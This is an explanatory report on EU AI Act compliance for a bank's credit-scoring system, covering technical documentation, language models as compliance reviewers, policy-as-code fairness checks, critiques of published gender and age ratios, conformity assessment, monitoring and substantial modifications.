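John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have proposed a version that includes a search for faults. The team gains confidence in a claim by eliminating specific doubts about the claim, the evidence or the reasoning, not by collecting favourable evidence. The bank could have internal audit write the doubts before the development team adds its evidence. The method takes too much work to use for every requirement, so the bank should keep it for claims such as effective oversight and use the matrix for the rest.

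### How complete documents are in practice

People tend to leave out the parts of the documentation that an authority would need most. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Most had no legal duty to write anything, so a regulated bank should do better, but its developers may also prefer describing what they built to describing how it fails.

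Many developers also don't know what the law requires. In interviews, Lucaj and colleagues found that the 13 participants without a legal background were unaware of the Act's documentation requirements. Participants in banking and finance were more aware of the need to document early than those in start-ups. Developers said they would mainly record information that their tools generated automatically as they worked, which is one reason to collect evidence during training.

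### Language models as reviewers of drafts

Sovrano, Hine and colleagues tested whether language models could find what is missing from technical documentation (*Simplifying software compliance*, 2025). They turned Annex IV of the EU AI Act and the articles it refers to into 65 yes-or-no questions. They worked from an earlier version of the Act, and the final version would need six more questions. Two of the researchers then used IBM's online tutorials to write draft documentation for a credit-approval system and a system that predicts medical spending. The drafts lacked about half of the required information.

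Three tools checked the drafts. Two were versions of ChatGPT from June 2023 that read the text directly. The third, DoXpert, retrieved the most relevant paragraphs for each question and had GPT-4 answer from those alone. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply the following errors across both drafts.

| Tool | Missing items it overlooked (of 67) | Items it wrongly reported missing (of 63) |
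|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 30 |
| DoXpert | 19 | 4 |

Sovrano and colleagues prefer DoXpert because it made the fewest errors overall. For a provider, though, overlooking a gap is worse than raising a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes while a gap can stay in the file until an authority finds it. By that standard, GPT-4 did better than DoXpert because it overlooked fewer gaps, despite its many false alarms.

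The researchers then filled the gaps DoXpert had found, which lengthened the credit-approval document from 10 to 21 pages, and gave both documents to three legal experts. A majority of the experts still answered "no" to 16 of the 130 questions. DoXpert had approved 11 of those 16. It agreed with the majority on only two more questions per document than a tool that always answered "yes" would have.

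The experts disagreed with each other on 22% of the questions about the credit-approval system and 32% of those about the medical one. They needed about an hour and a half per document. One of them later became a co-author, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent.

Some of the models' errors would be hard to spot in a quick review. Asked whether the credit-approval system had a risk management system, GPT-3.5 answered yes and cited the reliability of the system's learning algorithm and methods for explaining its decisions, neither of which is a risk management system. It also rated the installation instructions as well covered while stating that the document didn't explicitly mention them. GPT-4 missed a declaration of conformity that was in the file.

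Today's models are far stronger and should make fewer of these errors. All three tools also assessed the text rather than the system, which is a more serious problem. When DoXpert found no assessment of human oversight, the researchers added paragraphs describing several layers of it, and the tool no longer flagged the omission. But the system was a prototype based on tutorials, with no lender's staff to oversee it.

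A language model can write such paragraphs too. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well models judge compliance, using realistic excerpts of technical documentation that a model wrote from a short system description and a chosen level of compliance. The model had to invent coherent technical facts to match. A bank that asks a model to "complete" its file could get invented facts too. It is safer to give the model the matrix and the test reports, require it to cite an identifier for every factual statement, and have it leave a gap wherever there is no report. A reviewer then has to open the cited reports, because the model can cite a real identifier for a claim that the report doesn't support.

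### Signs that the file has failed

A document can be accurate on release day and wrong a month later. Paul and Nandy give the example of a model card that still lists false statements in 3% of a chatbot's answers after the real rate has climbed to 9%. At the bank, the quickest way to check whether the file is current is to compare its version number with the one in yesterday's log. The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes asking how often the provider reviews its documentation. A fixed schedule alone isn't enough, since a model can change the day after a review.

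A missing date or version is harder to notice because the figure may be correct. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues complain that when an auditor asks for proof, the evidence is often six months old. For the credit-scoring model, their own article reports a gender ratio of 0.818, which passes the limit of 0.80, and a breakdown by group with a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. Both figures can be right if they measure different things, but an auditor can only tell if each is labelled with its data set, formula and model version.

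Untested claims often contain words such as "robust", "regularly" or "appropriate". The bank can look for them by giving someone outside the team ten sentences from the file and an hour to find the evidence for each. If the file states that "officers regularly review the model's performance" and that person finds only a calendar invitation, the bank should start the reviews or delete the sentence.

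## Checking compliance with tests and automated rules

Software can produce much of the evidence in the bank's file by running the same checks every time the data or the model changes. Policy as code means writing a rule in a form that software can evaluate. Security engineers already do this, for example to block releases that would leave a database open to the internet. AI rules are just as easy to run, but deciding what they should measure is harder.

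### What a rule contains

Each rule specifies a metric, a comparison, a threshold and a consequence. This one is a plain-language version of a rule that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues wrote for credit-scoring data:

```
Rule:          credit-data-bias
Metric:        ratio between the genders' outcome rates
Comparison:    at least
Threshold:     0.80
Reason:        US Four-Fifths Rule (1978)
When:          before training
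If it fails:   block
Linked risk:   R-042
```

The rule is a text file that the team keeps with the model's code. A pipeline, the automated steps that turn code and data into a release, reads the file, calculates the ratio from the current data and compares it with 0.80. It stores the result with the time and the threshold. If the check fails, the pipeline can only log the failure, warn the team and carry on, or block the next step. Because the team keeps every version of the file, an auditor can see who changed a threshold and when.

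### Extending a security format to AI

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues extended OSCAL, a format from the US standards institute NIST that cloud companies use to show the US government that their services are secure. OSCAL has standard documents for the rules, the test plan, the results and the list of problems still to fix. The researchers added 16 properties that AI rules need.

| Question | Properties |
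|---|---|
| What does the rule check? | Metric, comparison, threshold, target (system, data set or model) |
| When and how? | Phase of the life cycle, method (automatic, manual or both), time window |
| What happens on failure? | Severity, consequence |
| Why does the rule exist? | Links to the risk, its treatment, the company's objective and its policy |
| Why is the threshold defensible? | Reason for the threshold, criteria for accepting the remaining risk, record of who was consulted |

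To use the tool, a developer adds two commands to the training program. While the model trains, the tool checks the rules and records the software libraries, the computing environment, and digital fingerprints of the data and the model. If a check fails, the tool adds the failure to the list of problems to fix.

The first author, Rodrigo Cilla Ugarte, founded Venturalitica, which makes the tool, as the article discloses. The code is open source. The researchers tested the tool themselves on two systems and did not report on any other users. For the first test, they trained a simple credit-scoring model on the German Credit data set, which has 1,000 past loans.

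| Check | Result | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: balance between defaulted and repaid loans | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Passed |
| Data: gender ratio | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Passed |
| Data: age ratio | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Failed |
| Model: accuracy | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Passed |
| Model: difference between the genders' approval rates | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Passed |

The researchers reduced gender bias by giving some loans more weight in training. They grouped loans by gender and by whether they were repaid. Each loan's weight is the share of the data its group would make up if gender and repayment were unrelated, divided by the group's actual share. For example, the data set has 201 repaid loans labelled as women's. It would have 217 if gender and repayment were unrelated, so each of those loans gets a weight of 217/201, or about 1.08. With the weights, approval rates for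 men and women differed by only 1.2 percentage points, but the article doesn't give the difference without them, so we can't tell how much the weights helped. The age problem remained because the weights dealt only with gender.

The two checks on the model are easy to pass. A program that approved everyone would pass both, even though it would be useless to a lender. It would be 70% accurate on the full data set, because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid, and it would treat men and women identically.

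The second test, on a ready-made model that outlines organs in CT scans, shows that the same tool can run on a very different system. It produced 37 results, broken down by patients' age and gender, but the article doesn't report what they were. The article places this system under Annex III of the AI Act, although medical devices normally become high-risk through the product laws in Annex I.

### What the gender ratio measured

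The article's two gender ratios, 0.818 and 0.787, fall on opposite sides of the 0.80 threshold. The second is the "positive rate" for men (27.68%) divided by the rate for women (35.16%).

In that second ratio, "positive" means a bad loan. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) uses the same data and counts 109 defaults among 310 women and 191 among 690 men, which gives default rates of 35.16% and 27.68%. So 64.84% of the women and 72.32% of the men repaid, a ratio of 0.897, which passes comfortably.

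Both ratios come from the same gap of 7.5 percentage points, but the ratio for defaults is further from 1 because defaults are rarer. The two ratios can differ much more than this. If 1% of men and 2% of women default, the ratio is 0.50 for defaults and 0.99 for repayments. The same data can therefore pass or fail a rule that specifies only "gender ratio, at least 0.80", depending on which outcome the programmer coded as 1.

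The published figure of 0.818 is neither of these ratios. In Venturalitica's *Level 1*, a tutorial that reproduces the result, the developer links "gender" to a column called "Personal status and sex", whose four categories combine the two. Penn State's *Analysis of German Credit Data* gives enough detail to calculate how many borrowers in each category repaid, once its swapped headings for good and bad loans are corrected. The labels below follow the correction in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019).

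| Category | Borrowers | Repaid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorced or separated men | 50 | 30 | 60.0% |
| Single men, and women who are or were married | 310 | 201 | 64.8% |
| Married or widowed men | 548 | 402 | 73.4% |
| Single women | 92 | 67 | 72.8% |

The lowest share divided by the highest is 0.818. So the "gender" check almost certainly compared divorced men with married and widowed men.

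The second row also makes the other two ratios unreliable. Its 310 borrowers are the "women" in the calculations above, but they include single men. The data set's original documentation had the wrong labels, and nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from this column. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) criticizes researchers for still using it to measure gender bias years after the correction. The tool ran as designed and stored a valid record, but that record can't be used to compare women and men reliably.

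### What the age ratio measured

The failed age check has a similar weakness. The tutorial's rule uses "raw age", so it seems to treat each year of age as a separate group. Only 28 borrowers were aged 60 to 64, an average of fewer than six per year of age, so a few defaults can produce a very low ratio.

Penn State's table also groups the borrowers into five age bands. The share who repaid ranges from 57.9% for those aged 25 or under to 75.0% for those aged 60 to 64, a ratio of 0.772. That passes the 0.50 threshold but would fail the 0.80 threshold that the researchers set for gender. It also points to a more useful finding than the original failure, because the youngest group, which has the lowest repayment rate, has 190 loans in the data.

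Venturalitica rightly warns developers not to lower a threshold just to pass a test. But changing the groups from single years to bands would also turn this failure into a pass, without changing the threshold. A rule therefore has to define its groups and their minimum size, and changing either needs the same approval as changing the threshold.

Even for a simple rule, the test can calculate something different from what the rule states. The tutorial requires defaulted loans, which it labels "rejected", to make up at least 20% of the data, but its result of 0.429 is the 300 defaults divided by the 700 repaid loans rather than by all 1,000 loans. Under that formula, a data set with only 17% defaults would pass.

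### Choosing the outcome and the threshold

The four-fifths rule compares the rates at which an employer selects job applicants from different groups. Neither the AI Act nor the Consumer Credit Directive adopts it, and there is no good reason to use a rule of thumb for American employers to decide what is acceptable in European lending. *Group Fairness Metrics* describes such comparisons as only "very loosely inspired" by the law on indirect discrimination.

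The check before training misapplies the US rule because it compares borrowers' repayment rates instead of the bank's approval rates. The field that records the reason for the threshold shows where 0.80 came from, so readers can challenge it. The complete rule files in Venturalitica's *Full Lifecycle*, which developers can copy, omit this field.

A ratio also doesn't show whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would explain. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* proposes testing for this. In the two groups of borrowers, 201 of 310 and 499 of 690 repaid, and a standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.017. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly one sample in 60. The same data pass the four-fifths rule but fail a conventional significance test. With 100 borrowers instead of 1,000, the same gap would probably pass both.

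The bank must also decide what kind of equality to measure. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* discusses four definitions that suit lending.

| Definition | What should be equal |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Approval rates of the groups |
| Conditional statistical parity | Approval rates of applicants in similar circumstances, such as the same income and job |
| Equal odds | Approval rates among people who would repay, and among people who wouldn't |
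| Sufficiency | Repayment rates of people with the same score |

Fairness criteria can conflict. If one group of borrowers repays less often than another, a perfectly accurate model would approve that group less often and so break statistical parity. Forcing equal approval rates could lead to more defaults in the group the rule is meant to protect. Equal odds allows different approval rates, but the bank can't fully measure it because it doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid.

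It makes sense for the bank to start by comparing approval rates for all applicants, then for those in similar circumstances. It could keep 0.80 as the threshold for closer examination, as long as nobody treats 0.81 as proof that the lending is lawful.

### Forty-three checks for generative AI

Paul and Nandy wrote a larger set of rules for systems that generate text, such as a chatbot that advises people on loans. Their framework, Governance-as-Code, has 43 pass-or-fail criteria in six modules.

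| Module | Criteria | Articles | When it runs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 | Before release | The supplier's summary of its training data exists and software can read it |
| Risk registry | 8 | 9 | Before release | A relevant change triggers a new assessment |
| Robustness testing | 9 | 15 | At the release decision | The system resists enough of a set of attacks |
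| Output monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 | At the release decision | Advice doesn't depend on the user's age or gender |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | 14 | In use | Every type of action has a mode of human oversight |
| Audit logging | 7 | 12 | In use | Each log entry names the article it concerns |

The rules run in Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for policy as code. Where the Act uses a vague word such as "appropriate", the provider has to declare a number and record where it came from. For robustness, Paul and Nandy use a formula:

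threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated drop)

The baseline is the performance the provider claims in its technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks, tolerates a drop of three points and uses a floor of 90%, the threshold is 92%.

The formula shows how the threshold is chosen, but the provider still controls most of that choice. A provider that claims only 85% in its documentation has to meet a threshold of 90%, while a competitor that claims more has to meet 92%. The floor is therefore the only real protection against a threshold that is too low, and no harmonised standard sets one yet.

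One test for bias in free-text answers sends a chatbot the same question many times and changes only a detail about the user, such as age, income, region or gender. It measures eight features of the answers, including how strongly the chatbot recommends something, how often it hedges and how many figures it gives. The chatbot fails if any feature differs significantly between groups after a correction for running eight statistical tests.

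A rule that passes a system when a test finds no significant difference makes a vague idea measurable, but it is easier to pass with a small sample. A team that sends 20 questions is less likely to find a significant difference than one that sends 500. The rule should also set a minimum number of questions and the largest difference the team will accept.

### The comparison with a manual audit

Paul and Nandy tested the framework on two companies' systems and compared the results with manual audits.

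| | Advisory chatbot | Marketing text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Category | High-risk (point 5(b), credit) | Transparency duties only |
| Daily volume | 12,000 questions | 3,500 texts |
| Issues in the manual audit | 8 | 4 |
| Of these, found with the framework | 8 | 4 |
| Manual audit | 72 hours | Not reported |
| Audit with the framework | 18 hours | Not reported |

The 75% saving comes from the chatbot alone. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures the software had flagged. The checks also added about 45 minutes to each release.

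The researchers describe the auditors only as a "legal-plus-engineering team". They don't name the team or state how many people it had, whether it was independent, or whether it finished before anyone saw the software's results. If the same people wrote the 43 criteria and carried out the audit, perfect agreement would be unsurprising. The 18 hours also don't appear to include writing the rules and connecting them to the company's systems, which the bank would have to do first.

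All eight problems with the chatbot were missing items, such as a log entry, a bias test, a reassessment or the source of some training data. Software is good at finding gaps like these. We learn less from the comparison about whether software can judge work done badly. The researchers also didn't test a system that complied, so we don't know how many false alarms the rules would raise.

Some of the findings are debatable. Staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers. Under the paper's framework, this was far too few to detect a 5% fall in quality with 95% confidence. If detecting the fall means finding at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 answers are enough. Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points would take up to 385. The paper's main principle is that such numbers should be declared, but it doesn't give the sample size it required or the threshold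 the chatbot missed in the attack tests.

Three of the four findings on the marketing generator cite Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply only to high-risk systems. The company might still want to fix those problems, but only the fourth, a missing machine-readable mark on the generated texts, breaches a requirement of the Act that applies to the generator.

### Checking how records are connected

The rules so far mostly compare a number with a limit. Ontology-based checking is designed for duties that instead depend on how several records are related, such as whether the model used for a refusal had an approved bias report. An ontology is a vocabulary that defines kinds of things, such as decisions, models and reports, and the relations between them. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026) uses one to check an AI system that allocates computing time among research groups.

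For each decision, the system produces a small network of linked records. A person writes a duty in a structured form, and software translates it into a rule about the network. One rule requires a link from the decision to the model that made it. Another takes the difference between two groups' shares of computing time, divides it by the larger share, and reports a violation if the result exceeds a declared limit. For the repayment rates of 64.84% and 72.32%, the same formula gives 0.103.

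Teams can combine rules into profiles for different countries without changing the system. In one test, a decision with no explanation passed the US and Chinese profiles but failed the European one. A typical check took between 15 and 62 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a loan decision.

The evidence for the approach is thin. Sharma and Kunkel ran 24 tests on cases they made by hand, so the results show that the rules work as intended but not that they catch real mistakes. Their argument that policy as code handles linked records poorly is partly about convenience, since a program such as Open Policy Agent can check the same links if the team first collects the records in one file. The shared vocabulary is more useful when several departments or companies keep the records. A bank with one scoring system can probably start with ordinary rules.

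### Checks that never ran

When a check reports no failure, the software may also have skipped it. According to Venturalitica's *API Reference*, the tool normally skips a rule if it can't find the metric or the column, or if the calculation fails. A strict mode turns these into errors, and it turns on automatically in the pipelines that companies use for releases. A data scientist who runs the tool on a laptop could still get a report with no failures that leaves out the most important rule. Sharma and Kunkel warn of a similar problem, where a rule never finds a violation because it refers to a type of record that the system never produces.

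The safer design is to fail closed, meaning a model can't move forward unless the required evidence exists. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) identifies this approach in a framework by Butt and colleagues. The paper reviews 44 studies of how teams build responsible AI into the routine work of training, releasing and running models. It doesn't include Governance-as-Code or the OSCAL extension, but both fit its main finding that researchers are turning principles into rules, release gates and stored evidence.

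The review also found few tests in production. Many studies propose a design or a prototype, and people still have to translate the law into rules by hand. Different people may translate it differently, and the rules go out of date when the law or the system changes. One of the studies examined 85 open-source projects that use tools for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their developers regularly logged training results but rarely logged fairness metrics. Even teams that calculate these metrics may therefore have no record of them to show an auditor.

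The boundaries of this field are unclear. Two of the reviewers independently decided which full texts to include, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.28). They settled the differences by discussion, but another team could reasonably have chosen different studies.

### Benchmarks and language models as assessors

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translates the AI Act into technical requirements for large language models and assigns existing benchmarks to those requirements. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), the COMPL-AI suite had about 27 benchmarks, and none of the 12 models tested fully met the requirements. Some requirements had no suitable benchmark.

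Those results are two years old and reveal little about current models, which are far more capable. The gaps in the benchmarks may matter for longer, because improving the models doesn't add the missing tests. The suite also tests only language models, so it can't assess the bank's loan model. If the bank added a chatbot, the suite would test the underlying language model but not the instructions, documents and filters the bank had built around it.

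Language models can also assess compliance. *AIReg-Bench* compares their ratings with those of legal experts, and its first experiments showed promise and clear limitations. Agreement with experts is a reasonable target, but experts can disagree with each other, as they did in the study by Sovrano and colleagues.

A language model's verdict can also change when the system under review hasn't. Bena and colleagues, cited by Nirujan and colleagues, found that changing the order of the prompts and examples could change the verdict. A supplier's update to the model can have the same effect. The bank could have a language model read every new version of its documentation and flag passages for a person to review. The bank should record which language model it used and repeat the review with the material in a different order. If the two verdicts differ, a person should decide. The bank should never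 release a model on the basis of a favourable verdict alone.

### Whether a passed check proves anything

Critics can fairly object that a passed check shows only that a substitute for the legal requirement met its target. For example, the software checks for discrimination, which the law forbids, by comparing two rates. Once a team knows which rates count, it may improve those and neglect everything else. Venturalitica's *60-Second Quickstart* is open to this objection because it says it will turn compliance into "a deterministic engineering problem". The calculation may be deterministic, but people still choose the groups, the outcome and the threshold.

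Paul and Nandy accept that passing the pipeline shows only that a system meets the criteria someone encoded, but they argue that people can dispute a declared threshold in a way they can't dispute a manual auditor's private sense of what is "appropriate". A supervisor who thinks a threshold of 0.80 is too low can challenge the bank on it.

The German Credit example supports both sides. The check passed but proved nothing about gender, as the critics would expect. But outsiders can discover this because the researchers published their rules, figures and data. A signed statement that "the team examined the data for gender bias" would have hidden the same mistake. The threshold was visible throughout and mattered less than the errors in the outcome, the groups and the data. A rule is only properly open to dispute if it declares all of these and the people who might object can see it. Rejected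 applicants normally can't, so any dispute depends on the supervisor or the bank's own auditors.

Automation can also spread an error into documents that look authoritative. In the quickstart guide, a sample of the technical documentation that the tool drafts from its results cites an age ratio of 0.36, but the same page reports 0.286.

### Which duties software can check

Both sets of rules leave out large parts of the Act. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues don't cover the organisation's duties, such as quality management under Article 17. Paul and Nandy also exclude those duties, as well as conformity assessment and registration, and they assume someone has already classified the system correctly.

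For the bank, the duties divide roughly as follows.

| Duty | What software can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatically, once people have set the rule** | | |
| Logging (12) | Every score has a complete entry, and nobody has altered it | Which events to record |
| Version control of the documentation (11) | The file, the log and the running model have the same version number | Nothing further |
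| **Partly** | | |
| Risk management (9) | Every listed risk has an owner, a measure and a recent review | Whether the list omits a risk, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data (10) | Missing values, group sizes and differences between groups | Whether the data suit the purpose and a difference is justified |
| Content of the documentation (11) | Every required heading and test report exists | Whether the text is true and sufficient |
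| Instructions (13) | The stated accuracy matches the latest test | Whether loan officers understand them |
| Human oversight (14) | The override works, and the log records it | Whether officers notice when a score is wrong |
| Accuracy and robustness (15) | Results meet the declared limits | Whether the metric and the limits are appropriate |
| **Not at all** | | |
| Classification (6) | – | What the system is for and whether an exception applies |
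| Accountability (17) | – | Whether the named people have the authority and time to do their work |

The middle group is the largest. Software can easily confirm that a signed report exists, but it can't easily tell whether the signer did the work.

What happens when a rule fails should follow the same division. DATA-07 requires someone to explain large differences, so the pipeline should block training if the report is missing, a calculation failed or a group on the approved list is absent. If it finds a large difference, it should hold the new model until the named reviewer has explained the difference or ordered a correction. It shouldn't block the model permanently, because DATA-07 doesn't require equal results.

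The team should test the rules as carefully as it tests the model. It can make up a table of 20 loans, calculate the expected result by hand, and compare that with the result of running the rule on the table. If the table contains only women and men but the report lists four groups, the rule is reading the wrong column.

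## Releasing the system and keeping it compliant

Even if its model has passed every check, a high-risk system can't go into use until the provider completes the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. Who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system (Annex III, point 1) | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards, and otherwise a notified body |
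| Any other use in Annex III, including credit scoring | The provider |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I) | Whoever assesses the product under its own law |

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, biometric providers must use a notified body if the standards aren't available. They aren't available yet, so these providers currently have to use one. Under the 2026 amendment's new rule for regulated products, adding AI doesn't by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. But if the product's own law lets manufacturers assess themselves when they follow harmonised standards, they can now do so only if they also follow standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

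### From assessment to registration

The bank's release involves five steps.

1. It carries out the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the high-risk requirements, and that the development process and monitoring plan match the documentation.
2. An authorised person signs the EU declaration of conformity.
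3. The bank adds the CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity, in digital form.
4. It registers itself and the system in a public EU database, with the system's purpose, inputs and basic logic.
5. As the deployer, it completes its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and sends the results to the supervisor.

The Act doesn't require the assessor to be independent of the developers. The bank should still have internal audit do the first step, because the team that wrote the first argument for human oversight left out its own failed test.

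A late fix can undermine the assessment. If a developer corrects the income field the day after the declaration is signed, the declaration covers a version that nobody uses, and the running version has no complete set of tests. The bank should freeze the version before the assessment begins and treat any later fix as a change to assess.

### What to monitor

In 2026, the European Union dropped its plan for a compulsory template for monitoring under Article 72. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only a few months before the bank's release. The bank can add this monitoring to its existing controls under banking law if those controls protect people equally well.

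| What to measure | How often | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late data from the credit agency | Daily | Engineer, who withholds the affected scores |
| Make-up of the applicants compared with the training data | Weekly | Data scientist |
| Approval rates by group, before and after officers decide | Monthly | Reviewer named in DATA-07 |
| Complaints and overturned refusals | Monthly | Complaints manager, who tells the lawyer about patterns |
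| Predicted and real defaults | Quarterly | Model-risk specialist, who can recommend retraining |

Credit-risk teams often use the population stability index to measure changes in the make-up of applicants. They subtract each group's share of the training data from its current share, multiply the difference by the natural logarithm of the current share divided by the training share, and add up the results across all groups.

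| Age | Training data | Current applicants | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| 25 to 60 | 75% | 68% | 0.007 |
| Over 60 | 15% | 12% | 0.007 |

The total is 0.083. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.10 is stable, so this result would not trigger an alert even though the share of young applicants has doubled. The bank therefore needs a limit for each group as well as for the total.

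### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. They must report as soon as they establish that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than a fixed deadline.

| Serious incident | Latest report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement across several member states | 2 days |
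| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

A credit-scoring system is most likely to cause a breach of fundamental rights law, such as the ban on discrimination. Suppose an update makes the system misread foreign payslips, so it gives many recent immigrants scores that are too low. A loan officer notices the problem on 3 July 2028. The bank is both provider and deployer, and the deadline can run from the day the deployer becomes aware. The bank should therefore plan to report by 18 July. If the officer's note goes unread for two weeks, the lawyer will have one day left to report.

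The bank should assign roles in advance. Any officer can raise an alarm, the head of consumer lending can switch off the scores, and the lawyer decides whether to report. If the cause is still unclear, the lawyer can send an incomplete report and add to it later. Until the provider has informed the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes, so developers shouldn't repair the faulty version in place. Switching off the scores protects applicants and leaves that version intact.

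### When a change requires a new assessment

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. It requires a new conformity assessment. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product law, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect.

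The definition of a substantial modification is hard to apply. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. Extending it to promotions, feeding it performance reviews and adding video analysis would probably be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether extending it from entry-level jobs to all jobs, or retraining it on the past year's applications, would be one. The table applies the same reasoning to lending. Because the credit-scoring system has no prompt, the second row is about a chatbot that advises borrowers.

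| Change | Probably routine | Probably substantial, unless planned |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Newer loans, the same inputs, and results within the approved limits | Error rates for one group exceed the limits |
| New prompt | The chatbot answers in shorter sentences | The chatbot tells each person which loans they qualify for |
| New data source | A new supplier of the same data, with matching test results | Rent payments become a new input |
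| New group of people scored | More applicants of a kind the instructions already cover | Self-employed applicants, whom the instructions exclude |

A change in who operates the system can also affect compliance. If outside brokers start using the scores without the officers' training, human oversight may stop working even though the software is the same. Changing the settings can affect compliance too, since raising the score needed for a loan changes who gets one, even if the code stays the same.

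Whether an update requires a new assessment depends on what "affects" means. Almost any retraining changes accuracy slightly, so a strict reading would require a new assessment for nearly every update. If only an outright failure counted, a provider could make its system much worse as long as it stayed within the limits. CERRE favours counting only significant effects and wants routine updates to remain exempt. Its project received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that reading. The reading is still sensible, because a system becomes less accurate if its provider is afraid to update it.

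The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject in June 2026. Until they appear, the bank could use the test in the draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which defines substantial modification in much the same way. The test is whether a software update creates new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose young applicants' approval rate is 0.88 times that of other applicants, and the bank lets each update lower this ratio by up to 0.01 from the previous version. Eight updates could take it to 0.80 without failing a check. The bank should compare every new version with the one it originally assessed. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodic reassessments to catch such drift, but notes that they would add to providers' work.

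If the bank tests an updated model by using it for one real applicant in ten, an authority could treat this as putting the modified system into use. It is safer to run the new model alongside the old one without showing officers its scores, so that it can't affect anyone's loan.

### The rebuilt retrieval index

Paul and Nandy give an example of a change that a team could easily miss. A high-risk chatbot that advises people on credit looks up passages in an index of documents before answering. Three weeks after release, the team rebuilds the index with updated documents, and the chatbot's rate of false answers to questions about its subject rises from 4% to 9%. The team doesn't reassess the chatbot because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, haven't changed.

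The scenario is invented, but the researchers found something similar in one of the systems they audited, a chatbot. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised its rate of false answers on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2% to 7.1%. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The framework monitors five signals: a shift in the pattern of answers over 24 hours, a changed document index, an edited prompt, a changed adapter (a small trained add-on to the model), and a new capability, which the team tests for monthly. The response has three levels.

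| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Software repeats the robustness tests within 4 hours |
| 2 | People also review the risks within 48 hours |
| 3, for a new capability | The provider repeats the full conformity assessment |

The Act sets neither the 4-hour nor the 48-hour limit, so a provider can choose others. Its definition of a substantial modification refers to a change to the AI system, which includes the index, so it doesn't support Paul and Nandy's assumption that rebuilding the index falls short of one because the weights are unchanged. If the instructions state an error rate of 4%, a rate of 9% makes them false and affects compliance with Articles 13 and 15. The provider probably needs a new assessment unless it planned for such a change.

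The third level, by contrast, goes further than the Act. If monthly tests reveal a capability that the chatbot had all along, the Act doesn't treat this as a modification, because nobody has changed the system. The provider still has to update its risk management and correct any problem.

The response should therefore depend more on the test results than on the kind of signal. Comparing digital fingerprints shows that the documents have changed, but a team that rebuilds its index every week will get an alert every week and may start ignoring the alerts. A better rule is to run the fixed questions after each rebuild and use the new index only if the error rate stays within the limit. The bank can treat a new version of the credit agency's score the same way.

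### Planning changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, can approve future changes to a device along with the device itself. The manufacturer describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan and, once the plan is approved, can make them without a new application. The FDA accepted such a plan in 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in 2022. The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts, and the bank could use the same structure.

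| Part | What it contains | The bank's version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retraining every six months on newer loans, with the same inputs and type of model |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release | DATA-07, tests against the limits set for version 1.4, approval by a named manager, and the old version kept ready |
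| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls them | Scores reflect current incomes, but young applicants could score lower, so each group has its own limit |

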